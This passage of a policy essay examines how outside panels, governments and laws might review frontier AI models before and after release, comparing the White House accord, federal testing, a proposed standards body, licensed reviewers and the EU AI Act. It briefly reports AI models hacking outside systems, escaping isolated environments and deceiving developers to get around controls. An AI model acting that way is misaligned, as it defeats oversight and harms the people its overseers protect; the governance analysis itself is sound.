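Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces. But the first option, keeping models internal, would be a serious problem for pre-release review even if only a few people favoured it. A company can use an unreleased model to write code and do research, so it keeps much of the benefit without facing any reviewers. Strict review at release makes this more attractive. The danger also remains. Some sources told Mills the models were hard to control even in internal tests, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

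The obvious remedy is to start the review when employees begin to use a model for real work. Developers have accepted part of this idea. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for any model that reaches the Critical level during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Ray also quotes Jain as wanting model development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

Outside assessors are also beginning to work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols provide for a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, a way to resolve disputes, and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest.

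This is a good reply when it comes to detecting danger. But all four organisations are technical specialists, and a company's decision to keep a very capable model for itself isn't purely technical. It affects competitors, customers who would have benefited, and people who would be harmed if the model escaped. A panel with the same access could represent some of these groups, but companies have so far invited only evaluators.

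### Harm during testing

A review just before release comes too late to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone cannot contain highly capable models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

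Reviewers can add to this kind of danger. To test what a model that can break into computers would do without safeguards, they have to create that dangerous version and give it something to attack.

The remedy is to review the plans for training and testing as well as the plan for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's precautions into stages: containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluations during training and conditions for halting development among the features of such policies. A panel could examine the test environment before the first dangerous test, much as Stanford's panel examines a research design before the project receives funding.

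A panel that reviews a model before training ends has less information, though, because nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do. The panel would have to judge the developer's precautions against a range of possible models. It could require the developer to stop training and report if a test result crossed an agreed threshold, and the panel would then meet again. That would take much more of the members' time than a single review of a finished model.

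### Changes after release

Developers keep changing hosted models after release. They train them further, relax a filter that annoys customers, or connect them to email and payment systems. A model that a panel approved for answering questions may be making purchases three months later.

The usual way to keep a review current is to repeat it at fixed intervals and after important changes. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under European rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes the model's abilities or a new connection to other software increases the risk.

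The second trigger is more useful than the first because companies replace their best models more often than every six months. But the developer decides whether a change has increased the risk. An outside panel could ask for a log of all changes and check a sample of those the developer considered unimportant. Reviewing every change would take too long and delay security fixes.

### Weights that nobody can recall

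The panel has only one chance to make the right decision about open weights, so it can first use a period of hosted access as a trial, as Heron's panel did. A trial shows how clinics use the model, whether its advice is good and what ordinary users try to make it do. It reveals much less about people who would fine-tune a private copy, because they have a reason to wait for the weights. Six months of hosted access without incident are therefore weak evidence that publishing the weights is safe, and the panel needs to test fine-tuned copies separately.

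A delay may still be worthwhile if someone uses it to reduce the risk. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, its developer could first give it to the maintainers of widely used programs and publish the weights after they have fixed what it finds. Reducing vulnerability to a new pathogen takes longer, so six months might be enough time to fix the software but far too little to protect public health.

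### Uses that nobody foresaw

Reviewers make developers aware of more risks. In 26 of the 35 smaller projects at Stanford, panellists raised ethical issues that the researchers had not mentioned. Bernstein and colleagues didn't follow the projects long enough to find out whether any of those problems occurred, or whether the problems that did occur were ones that neither side had thought of.

*Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that approval in advance is important but insufficient, partly because some researchers treat it as a box to tick before they can start, and proposes adding a review after the research. A panel that reviewed an AI model could meet again a year after release to compare what people did with the model against what the panel expected. If the panel had written down its predictions, with rough probabilities,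 it could learn whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate the risk of particular kinds of harm.

A retrospective review of a hosted model can still lead the developer to add a safeguard or close a service. A review of an open-weight model mostly improves the next release decision. It is also harder, because the developer has no record of what people do with downloaded copies. Heron's panel would have to gather evidence from clinics willing to talk, companies that built products on the model, and reports of incidents where someone identified the model the attacker used.

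## Ways to give a recommendation force

Heron's developer kept the weights closed because it found the board's advice acceptable. If it had published them anyway, it would have owed the board only a written explanation. Governments, companies and legislators have proposed or set up several ways to put more pressure on a developer. The table ranks five of them by the legal force they have, or would have once in effect.

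| Arrangement | Who reviews | Do several groups take part? | Who can stop a release? | What happens to a developer that refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company staff and an auditor the company hires | No | The company's own board | Bad publicity |
| Federal testing | Government officials | No | Nobody, on paper | No stated penalty |
| Industry-funded standards body | The body's own testers | Partly | Nobody at first, later the body | Nothing at first, later no access to the American market |
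| Licensed private reviewers | A private organisation with a state licence | Possibly | Nobody | It goes without a legal benefit |
| European Union law | Outside evaluators and the European Commission | Only as general advisers | The Commission, mostly after release | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal from the market |

### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. That day, President Trump told federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Duball gives the accord's other title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

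Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
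3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of these layers involves asking outsiders whether to release a particular model, so Heron's developer could pass its audit and still publish the weights. Only the board committee includes people who can stop a release, because directors can overrule a chief executive. But directors answer to shareholders, and clinics and possible victims have no seat on the committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so developers will again write the norms.

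The second layer works only to the extent that management listens to it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways that leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

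The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

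The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against. An auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but would then be judging its own work.

Desai (2026) warns about this kind of conflict in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*. The accord does not define who is qualified to do assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company that hired a friendly auditor to look at a narrow question would keep the promise just as much as one that hired a demanding auditor with wide access. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, and reports that state what the auditor left out.

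Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of accredited assurance and would probably gain customers if the companies adopted such rules. That is a reason to be careful about the remedy, especially accreditation, which established firms already have. But the criticism is easy to check against the accord's terms, which support it.

Brundage and colleagues offer a partial solution. They define four AI Assurance Levels, each giving more confidence in an audit's findings than the one below it. They recommend the first as a baseline for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. If the signatories had promised a particular level, customers would at least know whether two audits were comparable. Brundage and colleagues also say that the supply of auditors has to grow very quickly without losing quality, and a deadline three months after the signing makes that harder.

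Trump said on the day of the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not name possible members or say what the board could do. The board could become a multi-stakeholder body, but the task force that negotiated the December dates is made up of officials and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

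### Testing by the federal government

Government testers do not need the developer to hire them. The main American testing centre is still widely known as CAISI, from its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after release. By May 2026 it had voluntary agreements with five developers. It can tell a developer its findings but cannot forbid a release.

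In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The Trump administration had been considering some form of vetting for AI models since at least that spring. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and an early draft would have made the vetting compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

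The order that Trump signed on 2 June was milder. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that under the order, the government asks companies for early access, and that the administration had cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30. Trump also told agencies to design a framework for working with developers before a model's wider release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises clients that this voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

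Under the order, officials take part in choosing a laboratory's "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a powerful model before everyone else. This gives the government some influence over staged release as well as testing. Anthropic had already run an early-access programme for Mythos, called Project Glasswing. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, it makes sense to give it first to the people who can repair them. Officials may know which power stations or hospitals are most exposed, but they may also favour some organisations without good reason.

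Oddly, CAISI has no role in the order, and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why. The newsletter also quotes an argument for more government testing, which is that laboratories may have good reasons to raise alarms about their models but also profit from advertising how capable the models are, so the government needs to be able to check for itself.

The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, sent on 9 September, AI policy advocates asked Trump to release the framework and develop it openly. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they do not apply to the rules on who sees a model early, how long officials may keep it, or what happens after a bad result.

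The White House does not seem to have made the framework public, but it has been more open about other parts of its policy. It published the companies' December commitments, and *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had formally adopted a charter.

The secrecy makes it hard to tell how voluntary the arrangement is. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has in effect created a licensing regime without authority from Congress. It says the president decides which standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. It cites export controls that the administration placed on Anthropic's models in June.

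The order's wording does not support such a strong claim, because any company may refuse. But a company that refuses must still deal with the same government over exports, federal contracts and permits for data centres. If Heron's developer expected to lose a large contract, an informal request to wait would put far more pressure on it than anything in the accord. The request would also come without published criteria or an obvious way to appeal.

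### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal arrangement in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for an American standards body that would test the most advanced models under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive specialists and enough computing power for large tests.

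Review would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and sets thresholds. A model that reaches them is "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it, together with federal agencies and the national laboratories, for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other areas. It also looks for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
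4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities.

Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition for deploying a frontier model in the United States, so the body could block a release instead of only advising on it. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger were serious enough. This later arrangement would be stronger than anything else in the table, including European law.

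His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that supervises American brokers. Most brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine, suspend or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals.

The comparison with FINRA is weak partly because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can survive angering any one of them. If five AI companies shared the cost of the new body equally, each would provide 20% of its budget, and if one left, the others would each have to pay a quarter more. Compulsory fees would solve this only if membership were also compulsory.

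FINRA also focuses mostly on how brokers behave. It does not decide whether a share is good enough to sell to the public, but Hassabis's body would do something closer to that with models.

The third weakness is legal. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power unsupervised. A standards body that could keep a model off the market might face the same challenge. A federal agency would probably have to make the final decision, and its review would take time.

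The proposal is only partly multi-stakeholder. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who might well disagree about publishing Heron's weights, but Hassabis does not mention civil society or affected communities as members. He writes that the economic and philosophical questions raised by AI "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", but he treats them as questions to settle after the technical work. Heron's panel could not postpone such questions, because it had to weigh a technical risk against the needs of clinics.

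Heron might escape review. It is small enough to run on one hospital server, and if the benchmarks measured general ability, it could fall below the threshold despite its unusual skill in biology. The body would need a separate threshold for each dangerous ability and would also need to develop its own secret tests. Hassabis wants the body to have such tests eventually, but says it would at first design its tests in consultation with the laboratories.

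Many of Hassabis' competitors liked his idea. Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, names OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among its supporters, and a week after the proposal Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described it as gaining momentum. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei prefers a tougher body, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. The agency he wants could block model releases from the day it starts work.

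The difference matters most in the first years. A voluntary body can learn how to test models before anyone gives it a veto, and its early mistakes will do less damage. But the developers with the most to hide can stay away until Congress acts, which it may never do. Hassabis told Axios that the body should ideally be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). By early December there was no sign of it, although the accord's signatories had agreed to set standards together.

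### Licensed private reviewers

A state can also license private organisations to review models and reward the developers who pass. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced such a bill, SB 813, in California in 2025. The attorney general would designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, for three years at a time. Each organisation would submit a plan for auditing models and reducing severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would certify models that met its requirements and decertify any that stopped meeting them. The attorney general could revoke the designation of an organisation that had misled the state or lost its independence from the industry.

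Certification would be voluntary. A developer that had its model certified would get a defence against lawsuits for personal injury or property damage, provided that the model still had its certificate when the injury occurred.

Such a defence can be complete or only a presumption of reasonable care. A complete defence ends the case once the developer produces the certificate, even if the developer was careless in a way the reviewers missed. Under a presumption, the court assumes the developer was careful, but the victim can still win by proving otherwise. The complete defence gives developers a stronger reason to seek review but leaves victims worse off when the review was poor.

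Whether the reward is large enough depends on how likely the developer is to lose a lawsuit. Suppose, for illustration, that Heron's developer sees a 1% chance of losing one for $1 billion, an expected cost of $10 million. A certificate that halves this chance is worth $5 million, so if the reviewers insist on a six-month delay that costs $8 million in lost business, the developer does better to publish without a certificate. At a 3% chance, the certificate would be worth $15 million, and the developer would wait. The scheme therefore depends on ordinary liability law being a real threat, which is doubtful when victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular model.

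The requirement that the certificate still be valid at the time of injury is useful for open weights because it gives developers a reason to consider later risks before publishing. If reviewers withdraw Heron's certificate a year after publication, the developer loses its protection against claims for later injuries but cannot recall the copies that might cause them.

The main danger is that developers will choose whichever organisation is easiest to satisfy. In the United States, issuers of mortgage securities paid officially recognised credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many of the securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The attorney general's power to revoke a designation is meant to prevent this, but a lenient reviewer may look competent until something goes wrong.

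Despite the name, an organisation of this kind would not necessarily resemble Heron's panel. The bill emphasised expertise and independence more than seats for particular groups, so a firm of technical auditors might have qualified. SB 813 does not appear to have become law. It did not pass in 2025, and the legislature's two-year session ended in August 2026.

Similar ideas have reached Congress. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Section 112 dealt with licensed private reviewers. In July, Trahan's office published another text that uses such reviewers, the FRONTIER Act.

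*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security who would license and oversee independent verification organisations. The under secretary would also receive reports of serious incidents, including cases in which a model deceived its developer to get around controls. Rules on licensing these organisations and on the minimum content of developers' safety frameworks would be due from the under secretary within 180 days. A federal licence would at least prevent developers from choosing the state with the most lenient rules.

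*The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) also defines when a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the accord does not. The developer has done so if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, given the probability and size of each. Heron's panel had to make this kind of judgement, and the definition is harder to apply than it sounds.

Suppose publishing Heron's weights would bring $200 million in benefits, and a pathogen disaster would cost $1 trillion. If publication adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a disaster, the expected harm is $100 million and Heron passes. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and it fails. No evaluator can measure such a small probability precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so the result depends on who makes the estimate. A panel with a biosecurity specialist and a rural doctor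 would at least have to argue about the estimate openly.

Read literally, the definition also leaves out safer ways of releasing the same model. Suppose hosted access would bring $150 million in benefits with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, or $10 million in expected harm. Its net benefit would be $140 million, compared with $100 million for publishing the weights. Both plans pass, although hosted access is clearly better. Reviewers who could only certify or refuse could not recommend it.

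Neither federal text appears to have become law, and by the end of September the administration had chosen self-regulation. Federally licensed reviewers therefore have no models to certify yet.

### European Union law

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find, though it does not require a licence before release. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

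A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. If Heron has 30 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, its training took 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the threshold. The strictest duties would not apply to Heron unless the Commission used its power under the Act to designate the model because of its abilities. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it misses small models with one dangerous skill.

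A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer does not need outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic because the field has few evaluators, but it gives developers a reason not to search hard.

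Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The Act still applies to companies that do not sign, and they must show the Commission in some other way that they meet its requirements. This legal duty gives the code more force than the White House accord.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model through an API or its source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

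Before ordering anything, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the developer and make any offer to reduce a risk legally binding. This may turn out to be more useful than its more dramatic powers. Heron's developer promised its panel extra filters in three languages and could later have dropped them without penalty. If it had made the same promise in a dialogue with the Commission, and the Act's duties had covered Heron, the developer could have been fined for breaking the promise.

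The EU system still has no equivalent of Heron's panel. The Act's advisory forum has members from industry, small companies, universities and civil society, but it gives general advice and does not review particular models, so it has little power over individual releases. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but its members are independent experts rather than representatives of the people affected.

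Most of the Commission's powers will also matter only after a release, which is too late if the weights are open. An order to withdraw Heron could stop companies from selling services that use it, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. The threat of a fine therefore has to change the developer's mind before publication.

### Delay, cost and political control

Companies complain most about delay. Politico, quoted by Semafor, described the cut from 90 to 30 days as the industry's latest victory against heavier oversight. A 30-day review would take up about a fifth of the five months between Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, and a 90-day review would take up nearly three fifths. A rival might have a better model by the end of the longer review.

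These figures overstate the loss if the review overlaps with other work. A developer still has to write documentation, prepare its servers and run its own tests, so a review that begins three weeks before the model is otherwise ready delays release by only the remaining nine days. Delay also has public support. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The poll does not show how people would feel about going without a particular product for a month.

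A time limit on the review helps if the rules specify what happens when the reviewers miss it. The rules could reasonably let a developer release a hosted model after 30 days without an answer, but require it to withhold open weights until the reviewers respond.

Cost is a stronger objection for small firms than for large ones. A $2 million review would take 0.02% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but 10% if it earns $20 million. Desai accepts that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers and says that requirements should match the risks. Large developers may welcome expensive rules that keep competitors out, so their support for the Hassabis plan may not reflect public spirit.

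Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. That removes most of the problem, since few small firms can afford to train a frontier model. The exemption does not help a small firm with an unusually dangerous model, and it should not, because the harm to Heron's victims would be no less if its developer had only forty employees. A shared fund could pay for such a firm's review, as it could pay for assessors in general.

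Political control is the hardest of these objections to answer, because giving force to a recommendation usually means giving power to a government. Londoño, who welcomed the voluntary accord, told The Register that the June order could let officials use early access as a weapon, Tom's Hardware reports. An administration could delay a company whose chief executive had criticised the president, or demand changes to a model's political answers and call them safety measures.

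Circumstances in 2026 make political favoritism and retaliation a practical concern. Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" to Trump's supporters, and Anthropic depends on the Trump administration for early review and export permission. Companies can also influence the government. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. These reports contain no evidence that the donation bought lenient treatment or that officials delayed a model out of spite, but outsiders cannot rule out either while the criteria are secret.

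The usual protections are published criteria, written reasons and an appeal to a court. The EU has all three, and its Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. The American framework is formally gentler, but its terms remain secret and it offers the public none of these protections. An independent panel could add some protection, because an official would find it harder to pass off a political demand as a safety measure in front of a doctor, a security specialist and a rival developer's representative.

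Legislators could also make the process compulsory and leave the outcome to the developer. A law could require anyone planning to publish the weights of a highly capable model to submit the plan, wait 30 days, and answer the panel's advice in public, with a fine for skipping any of these steps. Heron's developer accepted the same duties by contract. Under such a law, no official or panel could block a model for political reasons, and a careless developer could no longer avoid review by declining to take part. That developer could still publish a poor reply to the advice and release the weights after the 30 days.
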